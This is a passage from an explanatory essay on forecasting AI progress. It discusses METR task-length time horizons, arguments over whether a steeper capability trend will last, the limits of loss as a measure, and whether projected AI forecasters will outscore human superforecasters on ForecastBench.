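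The abilities of AI agents, as measured by METR, have also grown faster than forecasters expected. *METR time horizons* discusses evidence that the length of software task AI can handle now doubles about every three and a half months instead of every seven, or grows roughly 10 times a year instead of 3. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, explains why a forecast for the end of 2026 already looked too low in February. The forecast implied that agents would still fail half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, at least some of the time.

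### Whether to extend the faster line

Extending the new, steeper line after an underestimate like this could lead to an overestimate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump in OpenAI's data may be a one-off. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress will slow again when the backlog runs out, and the average rate over the whole period would be a better guide than the rate since February.

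The faster line also rests on little data. Cotra and colleagues had 13 models, most of them from before the change. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Some other measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from December that tries to explain why the loss broke its trend while two indexes of capability did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

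A line that follows the industry's best model can also mislead because the leading company changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) separates the ECI results by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, but someone who saw both accelerations at the frontier might conclude that progress had become four times as fast. Anthropic may have made the same advance in reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later.

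Even a reliable forecast of loss wouldn't tell us when AI will get better at predicting people. OpenAI measured how well its models predict code, and Kaplan, who leads science at Anthropic, published his own company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

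### Checking the next extrapolation

Before relying on a trend line, it helps to ask what the score measures, what its baseline and maximum are, and whether the decision depends on what the score measures. The obvious next projection is that AI forecasters will pull ahead of superforecasters. If the two were level in July 2026 and AI forecasters keep improving by 0.015 a year, they will lead by about 0.02 at the end of 2027, which is as large as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

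ForecastBench would measure this lead on questions that mostly resolve within months, with market prices supplied for half of them. The human baseline dates from 2024. If superforecasters, who may now use LLMs for research, score 0.01 better in the new round, half of the projected lead disappears. If skilled humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the trend will flatten almost immediately and the lead will stay small.

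A bank that wants monthly inflation forecasts could reasonably plan around this projection, since its questions resemble those on ForecastBench. A foreign ministry planning for 2031 has much less reason to, because almost none of the scored questions are about events that far ahead. A phone company that wants to know which of its customers will leave needs a different trend line, drawn from repeated tests on its own customers.
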